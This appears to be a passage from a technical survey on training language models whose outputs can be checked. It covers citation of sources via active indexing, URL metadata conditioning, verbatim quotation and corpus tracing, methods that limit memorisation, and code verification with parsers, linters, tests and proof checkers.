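| SciQAG | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 65.7% | 66.6% |
| RepliQA | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | 24.8% | 31.9% |

Each set of questions measures accuracy in its own way, so the accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

Adding titles to the documents had almost no effect on SciQAG and RepliQA. Repeating the title after every sentence had worked for the biographies, but it did no better here, with a precision of 2.5% on both datasets. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the documents, because in real text a fact may be spread over several sentences and a question about it seldom uses the same words.

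Active indexing changed citations much more than answers. On SciQAG, citation precision rose by 30.2 percentage points and accuracy by less than one. This is some of the clearest evidence that training text can make a model's answers easier to check without making them much more accurate. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% for accuracy on SciQAG, with GPT-4.1 itself as the judge, but none of its citations were correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since GPT-4.1 had not trained on this corpus with these titles and no program restricted its citations to them, but it still shows that an accurate model may be unable to identify its sources.

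Active indexing also gave the model far more text, so some of the gain could have come from quantity alone. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained on RepliQA with increasing amounts of added data. Repeating the documents with their titles did not help. Adding paraphrases helped, but less than adding the same amount of active-indexing data. Citation precision was still rising when the added data reached 16 times the original corpus. Quantity and variety matter, but so does practice in using the titles. The practice data closely resemble the test, with questions followed by cited answers. To some extent, active indexing is instruction tuning done earlier and on the whole corpus.

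On RepliQA, the fact-to-source data alone gave a precision of 21.6%, compared with 12.6% for the source-to-fact data alone and 24.4% for both together. On ASQA, the fact-to-source data alone did slightly better than the combination.

### Why memorising titles was not enough

Huang and colleagues examined what the 7-billion-parameter model had learned from RepliQA by giving it progressively less of the original document and recording how often its first choice of title was right.

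| What the model sees before choosing a title | Passive indexing | Passive indexing with more repetition | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Passive indexing always puts the title after a long stretch of the document's exact words. Repeating the same text strengthens the connection between the two, so recall of the title from the full document rose from 27.0% to 74.6%. But the model can make this connection in ways that don't help with citing, such as recognising the particular sequence of sentences before the title. Most of the gain disappeared when the model was given only part of the document. A question and a short answer share even less with the original text, and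 the title never followed anything like them in training.

With repetition, the share of correct titles for the model's own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. The test had at most 1,000 questions, so this drop could be chance, and the right title was among the model's first ten choices slightly more often than before. The safe conclusion is that repetition did not help. Active indexing helped because it showed the model the same fact in many wordings, each with the title next to it.

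The drop from 66.4% to 54.2% in the last column has a different cause. A wrong answer gives the model a misleading clue to the source, so errors in the answer carry over into the citation.

### Guessing from the title

A model could also cite well by picking the title that sounds most relevant, without remembering the document. This is a problem on Wikipedia, where the source for a question about a person is often the article with that person's name. That may be why the 7-billion-parameter model reached a precision of 20.0% on ASQA before any indexing. In a preliminary experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model on trivia questions from TriviaQA, 59.6% of citations were correct but only 34.7% of answers were, so the model often named the right article without knowing the answer.

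RepliQA is a better test because its titles are less predictable. For each question and its answer, Huang and colleagues ranked 6,822 titles by how similar they were in meaning. The right title came 208th on average, and always choosing the most similar title would have been right less than 10% of the time. A model trained with active indexing on RepliQA alone reached 46.7%.

The model's precision was 55.9% where the right title was most similar to the question and answer, and 40.0% where it was least similar (average rank 761). The model evidently uses hints in the titles but does not depend on them. The similarity score comes from another language model and may miss some hints, so the 40.0% is not a pure measure of memory, but it is hard to explain by guessing alone.

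The model still guesses in some answers. When asked how Boston was dealing with unequal access to communications technology, it cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The expected source was a different document with Boston in its title. The cited title sounds plausible, so a reader who doesn't open the document might well accept the citation.

### Real titles and wrong documents

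As in the biography experiment, a program restricts every citation to titles in the corpus, so the model cannot invent a document. This removes the error that Niimi found in 17 of 100 references, but citations can still be wrong. On SciQAG, about two-thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations after active indexing named a real paper other than the expected one.

In one answer about why online communities decline as they grow, the model made reasonable points but cited a document on the far right in Canada for three of them. The document exists but is unrelated to those points. An invented title would have been easier to catch because a search for it would find nothing, whereas someone has to read a real document to see that it was wrongly cited. The restriction therefore makes errors rarer but the remaining ones harder to find.

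Larger models did better, but their citation precision was still low. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the highest precision on any of the four sets was 40.9%, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on ASQA. The commercial search engines that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 averaged 74.5%, although with different questions and human judges.

In GPT-4.1's evaluation of the best 7-billion-parameter model on RepliQA, 7% of answers cited a document that supported the answer but was not the expected one, so the precision scores on such questions are somewhat too low. In another 6.2% of cases, the model cited the right document but gave a wrong answer. These citations are still useful because the reader can open the document and find the error.

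A correct citation also does not prove that the model got the fact from the cited document. The models had probably read much of Wikipedia in their original pretraining, along with other pages that state the same facts. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the training examples with the most influence on an answer need not be the ones that contain the fact. Where the model got a fact matters to a developer who wants to find and correct the source of an error, but not to a reader who only wants to check a claim.

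### Citing from memory or from a search

The usual alternative is retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input for it to cite. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches using five retrieved documents per question. On RepliQA, the model that relied on its memory answered 31.9% of questions correctly. The model using retrieval answered 62.2% correctly with a good search program. It answered 19.8% correctly when four-fifths of the documents came from a weaker keyword search.

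Retrieval and memory often succeed on different questions. With good retrieval, 38.6% of the questions were answered correctly only with retrieved documents, and 8.3% only from memory. A combined system tried retrieval first and, when the search results looked insufficient, switched to a model trained to use both memory and documents. It reached 62.5% with good retrieval, hardly better than retrieval alone, and 32.9% with the weaker search, close to memory alone. Memory is therefore mainly useful as a backup when search is poor or unavailable.

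Retrieval processes about 130 times as many input tokens per question as active indexing, which uses most of its compute in training. The longest training run took 320 GPU hours, compared with 43 for passive indexing. That is a modest amount of compute for a corpus of 390 million tokens, but a sevenfold expansion of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to pretrain K2-Horizon would add more than 100 trillion tokens. Khalifa and colleagues sensibly suggest avoiding this by labelling only sources that are worth citing, such as Wikipedia.

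Training on a narrow corpus also causes forgetting. After continual pretraining on RepliQA alone, the models became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and their accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56.0% to about 50%. Most of this decline came from the narrow corpus rather than the titles, since training on the same documents without titles had a similar effect. Active indexing harmed the models' prediction of ordinary text least.

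Developers can also build retrieval into pretraining. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a small model goes through the pretraining corpus and inserts search queries just before specific facts such as names, dates and quantities. A program adds the documents that each query finds. The model then learns to issue a query before it states such a fact, and to use the results. The evidence is in its context when it writes, so it doesn't have to remember where it read something.

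### Web addresses before the text

Other research also adds source labels to pretraining text, but mainly to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, introduced MeCo, a method that puts the domain of each page's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. They did this for the first 90% of pretraining and used plain documents for the last 10%, so that the finished model would also work without an address.

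It looks like passive indexing with the label moved to the front, but the model learns something different. For a document with tokens w₁ to wₙ and a label u, MeCo lowers the sum of

−log p(wₜ | u, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

over the document's tokens. The address helps the model predict the text, and the model gets no training in predicting the address. Passive indexing instead adds the term

−log p(u | w₁, …, wₙ),

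which trains the model to name the source after reading the text. MeCo therefore teaches what text from a given site is like, whereas a citation requires the model to go from a claim to its source.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 160 billion tokens with MeCo matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the labels don't need to be meaningful to improve efficiency, as long as they show which documents belong together.

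In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) later pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages to compare the effects of adding full web addresses, quality scores, and labels for topic and format. Only the addresses sped up training, and they improved test results only when the prompt included five worked examples. The average score was then 47.8, against 46.7 for standard training. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers also ran MeCo and found no improvement over standard training, possibly because they used different data, models and tests.

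Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that other labels can help if they are detailed enough. Quality scores with three levels did not help, but with either much finer scores or full addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the result of standard training on 100 billion. Topic labels from a fixed list of categories did not help, while freely worded ones saved 20 billion tokens. This fits an earlier MeCo result, in which topics of two or three words, written by a language model, worked about as well as addresses. The differences in average score are only about half a point to one point, and were measured at a single model size.

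In some of these runs, Fan and colleagues put the label after the document and trained the model to predict it, as in passive indexing. The model learned to predict fine-grained quality scores very accurately. They did not test whether a model trained on appended web addresses could cite them when answering questions. The results of *CITE PRETRAIN* suggest that it would cite them poorly without further training.

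The position of a label matters, as well as whether the model is trained to predict it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose pretraining documents begin with their type, language, domain and source. At first, the developers train the model to predict these labels as well as the text. But the model has to predict each label before it has seen any of the document, so this also fails to teach it which source a fact came from. The developers later stop training on the labels and keep them only as context.

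### Steering is not citing

Labels at the front do give users a way to steer the model. Gao and colleagues put a web address before each question in a test of common-sense knowledge. Their MeCo model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of the anonymous message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. A made-up address, factquizmaster.com, also improved results. Starting from en.wikipedia.org made the model's text less toxic.

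The web address in a prompt is not necessarily the source of the answer, even when the address is real. The user supplies it before the model writes anything, and the model continues with text that resembles pages from that site. A reader who later sees "en.wikipedia.org" above the answer can tell which style the user asked for, but not which article to open or whether any article contains the claim.

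*URLs Help, Topics Guide* shows that a model can adopt a source's style while making false claims. Fan and colleagues had a model continue the words "Paris is known for". Given the address of a medical news site, the model correctly credited the city with the discovery of HIV, but wrongly credited it with the discovery of insulin and X-rays. Given the address of the *New York Times*, it gave a confident list that included the false claim that Paris is one of the "oldest cities in the world".

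They could also make the steering stronger. At each step, they computed the model's scores for the next token with and without the label, and multiplied the difference by a factor γ:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label).

Setting γ = 1 uses the label normally, and larger values exaggerate its effect. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 2, the model said Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". At γ = 4, the reason it gave was too much jewelry. With more suitable labels, stronger steering improved GPT-4o's ratings of continuations about health and history. But these ratings were for general quality, and nobody checked whether the cited kind of source supported the claims.

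Even a label that the model produces can be too broad to serve as a reference. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to add a tag to its answer when the user's prompt begins with a special token. The tag names the dataset behind the model's behaviour, which helps developers find and filter harmful training data. But a dataset may contain millions of documents, and a reader who wants to check one sentence needs to know which document to open.

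## Quoting and tracing text from the training data

Exact quotation lets a program do part of the work of checking a claim against its source. During pretraining, models store some passages almost word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. When a model repeats such a passage exactly, a program can find it by searching the corpus for the same string, without interpreting it. The reader then only has to decide whether to trust the source and whether the words mean the same thing in their original context.

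### Training a model to quote

Zhang and colleagues developed Quote-Tuning to make a model use its memorised text more often. They started with 20,000 questions from NaturalQuestions, a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program ranks them by QUIP-Score, using Wikipedia as the trusted corpus. The program selects a pair in which one answer quotes clearly more than the other and the two are nearly the same length. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. If none does, it drops the question.

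The pairs serve as training data for direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method. For a question x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, training lowers

−log σ(β [log (p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here p₀ is the original model's probability, p is the probability under the model in training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the answer with more quotation relative to the other answer. No human labels the answers. The model writes both, so the quotations tend to fit the question better than a pasted Wikipedia passage would.

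The table shows results for a Llama 2 assistant with 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues did not train the model on the ELI5 questions, so these test whether the quoting carries over to new questions.

| Method | QUIP-Score, NaturalQuestions | ROUGE-L, NaturalQuestions | QUIP-Score, ELI5 | ROUGE-L, ELI5 |
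|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| Prompt to rely on Wikipedia | 36.2 | 22.9 | 28.0 | 18.3 |
| Best-scoring of 32 answers | 50.4 | 23.3 | 37.6 | 18.7 |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5 | 24.2 | 41.4 | 18.3 |

Picking the best of 32 answers achieves much of the gain from Quote-Tuning without further training. However, the model must write 32 answers each time, whereas a model trained with Quote-Tuning does better with a single answer.

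Quote-Tuning is a post-training method that uses what the model stored during pretraining. It trains the model only on its own answers, not on Wikipedia pages, and the model has no access to Wikipedia when it answers. Meta has not published Llama 2's corpus, so Zhang and colleagues had to assume that it included Wikipedia. A second experiment, in which the base model continued Wikipedia passages, supports this assumption. Quote-Tuning raised the model's score from 25.7 to 59.2, while ordinary fine-tuning on the real continuations raised it only to 29.1. The model had apparently stored the wording already and had to learn to use it.

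Some of the gain may come from stock phrases instead of informative quotations. The tuned model's text was also more predictable to another language model. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as better fluency, but common phrases would also make the text more predictable.

The side effects were small. Scores on four general tests fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, while the share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. The tuned model seems to have declined to answer more often.

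One question was who had won the most Most Valuable Player awards in American professional basketball. The original model named LeBron James, with four championships, "followed closely" by Bill Russell with five awards. The tuned model named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who "won the award a record six times", a phrase that also appears in Wikipedia. The QUIP-Score rose from 3.9 to 60.6. A reader can look up the shared phrases but still has to check the rest of the answer. The main results measure this overlap, and nobody timed readers to see how much work it saved them.

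### Finding the words in the corpus

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a system that, unlike the QUIP-Score, shows where in the corpus a string occurs. They built it for the OLMo models, whose developers publish the complete training data. It highlights phrases in an answer that occur word for word in that data and lists the documents that contain them.

For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, from pretraining through post-training. Reading all of this for every answer would be far too slow, so the system uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that begins there. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the system looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in the list. The entry that shares the longest opening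 with this text must be directly before or after that place, so the system compares only those two entries. It runs these searches in parallel for every starting position in the answer.

The program then discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most distinctive of the rest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. A match counts as distinctive if it is long or contains rare tokens. The program retrieves up to ten documents for each match, merges overlapping matches, and ranks the documents by how many relevant words they share with the question and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

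Tracing a model's output to its training data only works if the operator has the whole corpus, and most commercial developers keep theirs private. An outsider can search the web for a model's words, but finding them there does not show that the model trained on that page.

Even with the full corpus, a match does not show that a claim is true. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. To start checking this claim, a user can open a matching document, read the surrounding text and often find the address of the original web page. But the system would highlight a popular falsehood just as readily, and the matching document might be a page that debunks it. Retrieved documents can also be off topic. A judge model gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat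 the documents as citations or supporting evidence.

A match also doesn't show where the model learned something. Another OLMo answer included a line calculating the number of ways to choose four items from ten, and the same line occurs in the post-training data. The model may have memorized the line, or it may have learned the method from thousands of other examples. Conversely, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports earlier findings that models can complete some passages word for word even though those passages did not appear word for word in the training data.

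### Whether familiar wording is a sign of truth

A corpus index can also count how often an answer's words occur, which might help predict whether the answer is true. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using RedPajama models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They counted how often short token sequences from the questions and the models' answers occur in that corpus. Two of their three datasets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, require the model to answer from memory, while the third, CoQA, has it take a short answer from a passage in its input.

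Each signal's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For questions answered from memory, the frequency of the question's wording scored only about 0.6. The probability that the model assigned to its answer predicted correctness better. Very frequent answers were often wrong, because many were templates or stock text. The clearest positive result came from CoQA, where answers that occurred often in the corpus were more likely to match the reference exactly, though the link was weaker under a more lenient scoring rule.

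Adding frequency counts to the model's own probabilities helped a little in detecting wrong answers. On test sets in which half the answers were wrong, the counts raised a small decision tree's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but a simple cut-off on the probabilities alone reached 64.2%, and the results varied widely between runs. Some of the errors that the counts helped to detect were trivial cases in which the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer.

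Unfamiliar wording is not a reliable sign of error either. The NQ-Open questions are ordinary, yet 44.4% of their five-token sequences never occur in the corpus. A true sentence can easily contain such sequences too. The study counted only exact matches, so a fact that the corpus often states in other words would look rare.

### Limits on memorisation

Quote-Tuning depends on memorised text, but many developers try to prevent memorisation. They remove duplicates partly because repeated text can make a model worse. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) measures this effect for exact copies of documents. Developers also want to avoid reproducing copyrighted or private text.

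According to *Merlin* (2026), a 2022 study found that deduplication, the removal of repeated strings, cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. A later study found that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact copies, so removing only exact copies leaves much of the memorisation in place.

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured how often a passage must be repeated in the training data before a model can quote it at length. They pretrained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, including groups of 500 book passages that each appeared a fixed number of times. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage. The 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 passages that appeared 128 times, and for 46 of those that appeared 32 times. For passages that appeared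 eight times, it reproduced the next 50 tokens in only two cases. The 1-billion-parameter model reproduced far less.

A model may still have difficulty quoting a passage it has stored. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began even slightly after the opening of the passage. Users seldom begin a question with the first words of a document, so these tests probably overstate what a model could quote in ordinary use.

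Memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts up to 256 times into corpora of 100 and 500 billion tokens and pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through the larger corpus. In further runs, the smaller model tended to forget text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text and placing it early. A developer who wants a model to quote an encyclopaedia would presumably repeat it and keep it in the data until the end of training.

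The conflict may be narrower than it appears. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the privacy threat from verbatim recall, especially for text that a model saw fewer than four times. But models can rarely quote such text at length. The passages they can quote are mostly repeated ones, which raise the strongest copyright and privacy concerns.

### A loss that prevents recitation

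Developers can also reduce memorisation without removing any documents. The Goldfish loss, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) introduced, leaves some tokens out of the training objective:

loss = −Σ gₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where gₜ is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the omitted tokens as context, but it gets no training in predicting them. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original. A fixed rule chooses the gaps from the tokens just before them, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps were random, the model could learn the missing tokens from other copies.

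The Goldfish loss requires some extra training text. In one comparison, a model needed 26.7 billion tokens to match standard training on 20 billion, as expected if the loss omits a quarter of the tokens. The method also works on large models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied a stronger version in continued training of models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and exact recall fell to nearly the level of the control text. Exact recall rose slightly for the larger model, probably because that model had memorised some of the omitted tokens in its original pretraining.

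*Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that were trained with the Goldfish loss throughout pretraining. The loss omitted about 2% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the larger model. The developers inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times and later asked the models to continue them. The continuations overlapped with the original text no more than they did for books the developers had not inserted.

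This result probably overstates the effect of the Goldfish loss. The corpus was about 180 times as large as the one Xu and colleagues used, so 128 copies made up a far smaller share of it, and the developers stopped inserting them before the last fifth of training. The findings in *Hubble* suggest that both differences would reduce recall even with the ordinary loss. Measuring the effect of the Goldfish loss would require training a second model of the same size on the same text with the ordinary loss.

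The Apertus models still largely reproduced 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from canonical works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with different line breaks, which change the tokens left out of each copy, so the models can learn from one copy the tokens left out of another. The models can therefore quote some of the most widely copied texts, but readers seldom need help checking those quotations.

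The developers also removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even if they had collected the pages years earlier. These pages contained about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. They also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers, so the model can't quote the details they replaced from memory.

### Turning quotation on and off

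In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) measured the conflict most directly, in effect by reversing Quote-Tuning. They collected 16,000 passages that a model had memorised and used a larger model to paraphrase them. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the first model to prefer the paraphrases to the originals.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters continued 15.6% of book passages largely word for word before training and 1.6% afterwards. When asked for a poem or the opening of a public-domain book, it gave a largely correct text for 26.5% of requests before training and 1.5% afterwards.

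Chen and colleagues then trained another 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, using instructions at the start of the input that allowed or prohibited copying. The preferred answer in each training pair depended on the instruction. They also mixed in general preference data to preserve the model's other abilities.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Web passages copied | Successful quotations on request |
|---|---|---|
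| Original | 19.9% | 28.0% |
| Trained to avoid copying | 15.7% | 5.5% |
| With the switch, copying off | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| With the switch, copying on | 16.1% | 27.5% |

With the switch on, the model quoted almost as well as before. The switch therefore resolves much of the conflict over what the model writes, but the passages remain in the model's parameters. Anyone who controls the instruction can turn copying back on, so the method protects a text less than leaving it out of the corpus would. Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting quotation to trusted public sources such as Wikipedia, and acknowledge that methods like theirs could also help people extract private text.

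### Quoting documents in the input

Retrieval avoids the conflict, because a model can quote documents in its input without having memorised them. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes two small models, Pleias-RAG-350M and Pleias-RAG-1B, that were mid-trained to quote such documents. Their base models were trained only on public-domain or permissively licensed text.

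The mid-training data consist of 3.1 million synthetic examples, about 9.5 billion tokens. For each example, a language model wrote a question that a randomly chosen excerpt could answer, and a keyword search found related excerpts. Another model then wrote reasoning and an answer, with a short literal quotation after each claim. Langlais and colleagues shuffled the excerpts in half of the examples so that the model being trained would not rely on the first one. In about 5% of the examples, they substituted an unrelated question to teach the model to decline to answer.

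The tests used questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. On one such test, HotpotQA, the two models were comparable to the best models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and on another, 2WikiMultiHopQA, they had the best results in the comparison. Of the 864 questions that both a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got wrong, the 350-million-parameter model answered 407 at least partly correctly. A judge model graded only the final answers, so these results do not measure how often the quotations were exact or supported the claims.

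When asked for the 2011 population of the village at the end of the A5117 road, the smaller model gave two figures for Helsby, 5,117 and 4,972. The first apparently came from the road's number, and the quotation after the second confirms that 4,972 is right. In the other quotation, the model replaced the source's "It" with "The A5117", so a string search would reject the quotation even though its meaning is the same.

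The second question, in Italian, asked who first recorded the song that the Beatles chose in place of "If You've Got Trouble". The model answered Lennon–McCartney. Langlais and colleagues present the question as solved, but the answer is wrong. The model's quotation, copied exactly from the source, names Buck Owens and the Buckaroos.

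## Code, mathematics and other text that a machine can check

Code and formal mathematics follow exact rules, so programs can check more than their wording. A program can also run code and compare the results with the expected ones. By contrast, a program that searches for a quotation can find the words but cannot determine whether they are true. Developers can check code and mathematics in training text as well as in a model's outputs. How much a check guarantees depends on the kind of checker.

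### What each checker establishes

A parser checks a program against its language's grammar and reports where the program breaks it. If Python's built-in compile function accepts a file, the file is grammatical Python. The program may still call a function that doesn't exist, because Python looks up most names only when the program runs.

A style checker, or linter, also checks code without running it. Pylint, a common one for Python, checks for problems such as unclear names, missing documentation and some likely errors, and gives each file a score out of 10. A high score shows that the code is tidy, but the code can still compute the wrong result.

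A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing establishes only that the program gives the expected results for those inputs. The following function shows how little this can tell us about the program.

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median, averaging the two middle values if the count is even."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
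    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The median function sorts the numbers and returns the one in the middle position. It compiles, its names and documentation are clear, and it passes a test that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2. But for 1, 2, 3 and 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5, because it never averages the two middle values. Tests that use only lists of odd length miss this error, but a single test with four different numbers finds it.

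A proof checker can cover every possible input. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) defines a formal derivation as a finite sequence of formulas that ends with the conclusion. Each formula must be a premise or an axiom, or follow from earlier formulas by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule leads from "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F" to "Q or P". A proof checker compares each step with the rules, so it doesn't matter what the letters stand for. The checker establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true.

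A proof checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is the one the user needs. For example, it would accept a proof that, for any non-empty list, the median function returns a number from the list such that at least half of the numbers are no larger and at least half are no smaller. This theorem is true, but the function still gives the wrong answer for 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose median is 2.5, the average of the two middle numbers. A person has to notice that the theorem doesn't mention averaging.

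Real training data contain similar errors. *Seed-Coder* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) shows a well-documented Python function that should print a message for each temperature range. It can never print "Freezing", because the condition requires a temperature both below 0 and above 1. At 15 degrees it prints "Very Cold" instead of "Cold", and at 35 it prints both "Normal" and "Hot". The function still parses, and it would pass a test that used only 5 and 25 degrees.

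### SwallowCode: filtering and rewriting Python

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) measured how much such checks contribute when developers apply them to training text. They built SwallowCode, a corpus of 16.1 billion tokens of Python, from the public collection The Stack v2.

They first compiled each of about 41 million samples and discarded those with invalid syntax, which left about 37 million. The compiler used Python 3.10 rules, so this step presumably also removed valid Python 2 programs. They then excluded samples that scored below 7 on Pylint, with an extra penalty for overly long comments, and kept 24.1 million.

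Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than the one being trained, then rewrote the code in two rounds. The first round improved names, documentation and error handling according to Google's Python style guide. The second made each sample self-contained, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into more instructive ones.

To measure the effect of each step, Fujii and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B on about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code, and changed only the code between runs. The table shows the share of problems the model solved in one attempt. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python tasks with tests, and HumanEval+ adds more tests for the same tasks.

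| Code used in training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 36.9% | 31.4% |
| After the syntax filter | 37.9% | 31.1% |
| After the style filter | 39.5% | 33.2% |
| After the first rewriting | 48.6% | 41.1% |
| After the second rewriting | 54.0% | 48.1% |

The syntax filter raised one score by a point and slightly lowered the other. These changes could be chance, because the researchers trained one model per version of the data, and scores often moved by a point or more between checkpoints of the same run. The style filter removed about a third of the samples and added roughly two points. Rewriting added about 15 points on both tests. When the researchers skipped the filters and applied the first rewriting to the original samples, the model still scored 46.5% and 40.7%.

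The mechanical checks therefore contributed least, and most of the gain came from text that no program had checked. Both filters come before the rewriting, so the final text might not pass them. The prompt for the second round specified code that runs correctly, but the pipeline never runs it.

The two columns also show how many incorrect programs pass a weak test suite. In the last row, about one in nine of the programs that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones.

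Fujii and colleagues measured only task accuracy. SwallowCode's clearer names and documentation might lead a model to write code that people can review more easily, but the study did not test this. For their mathematics corpus, SwallowMath, the 70-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages as clear, step-by-step solutions. In an otherwise identical training run, the rewritten text raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the grade-school problems of GSM8K from 52.9% to 65.4%, and on the harder MATH problems from 24.0% to 31.6%. More final answers were right, but the study did not measure whether the model's steps were easier to follow.

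### When a checker rejects good code

A parser can check syntax reliably only if it has the right grammar, which is easier to arrange for one language than for many. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) rewrote code in 15 languages and marked syntax errors with Tree-sitter, a parser that supports many of them, but did not filter on the results because Tree-sitter wrongly reported errors in too much valid SQL, C, C++ and C#. This is probably because SQL has many dialects, and C and C++ programs contain macros, which a compiler expands before parsing.

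*Seed-Coder* also used parsers such as Tree-sitter but discarded the files that failed. If its parsers made similar mistakes, this filter removed valid code mainly from certain languages. Syntax filtering achieved little for SwallowCode, even with Python's own compiler, so leaving out a syntax filter was probably the better choice for a corpus in many languages.

Test suites can reject good code too. Some tests in MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, call functions with unconventional names such as is_Power_Of_Two. A model trained on restyled code tends to write is_power_of_two instead, so the test cannot find the function and fails. In SwallowCode's first round of rewriting, this mismatch lowered the MBPP score by about 10 points, and Fujii and colleagues stopped using the benchmark.

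The effect was far larger for Gupta and colleagues, who continued the pretraining of a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of code.

| Code used in training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 28.7% | 58.7% |
| Rewritten code | 40.9% | 5.6% |
| Half of each | 30.5% | 60.3% |

In a smaller, Python-only experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model did the rewriting. It standardised the code less, and the model trained on its output scored 57.7% on MBPP.

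Both teams attribute the drop to the names rather than to a loss of ability. This is plausible, but the cleanest test would be to correct the names and run the programs again. If they are right, the rewritten corpus made the checker less reliable by greatly increasing the rate at which MBPP's tests rejected correct programs. A programmer whose existing code calls is_Power_Of_Two would get the same error, so the benchmark is not solely to blame. Developers who want a model's code to be checkable have to preserve the names and formats that other programs expect.

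### Running programs to produce training text

Gupta and colleagues did run the code in one part of their synthetic data, for which a model wrote programming problems with solutions. Running each solution in an isolated environment eliminated about 28% of the examples and left 22 million. Because a model wrote both the problems and the solutions, a program that passes may still not solve the problem as worded, as with the model-written tests that Gureja and colleagues examined.

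For another part, a model added instructions to existing programs so that they would print a trace, a record of variable values and branches taken. The team ran each program three times and discarded those with empty or inconsistent traces, which left 1.3 million programs in 14 languages.

Because such a trace comes from running the program, the training text accurately describes what the program did, even if the program is faulty. For example, a trace of the median function above would correctly record that it returned 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, although the median is 2.5.

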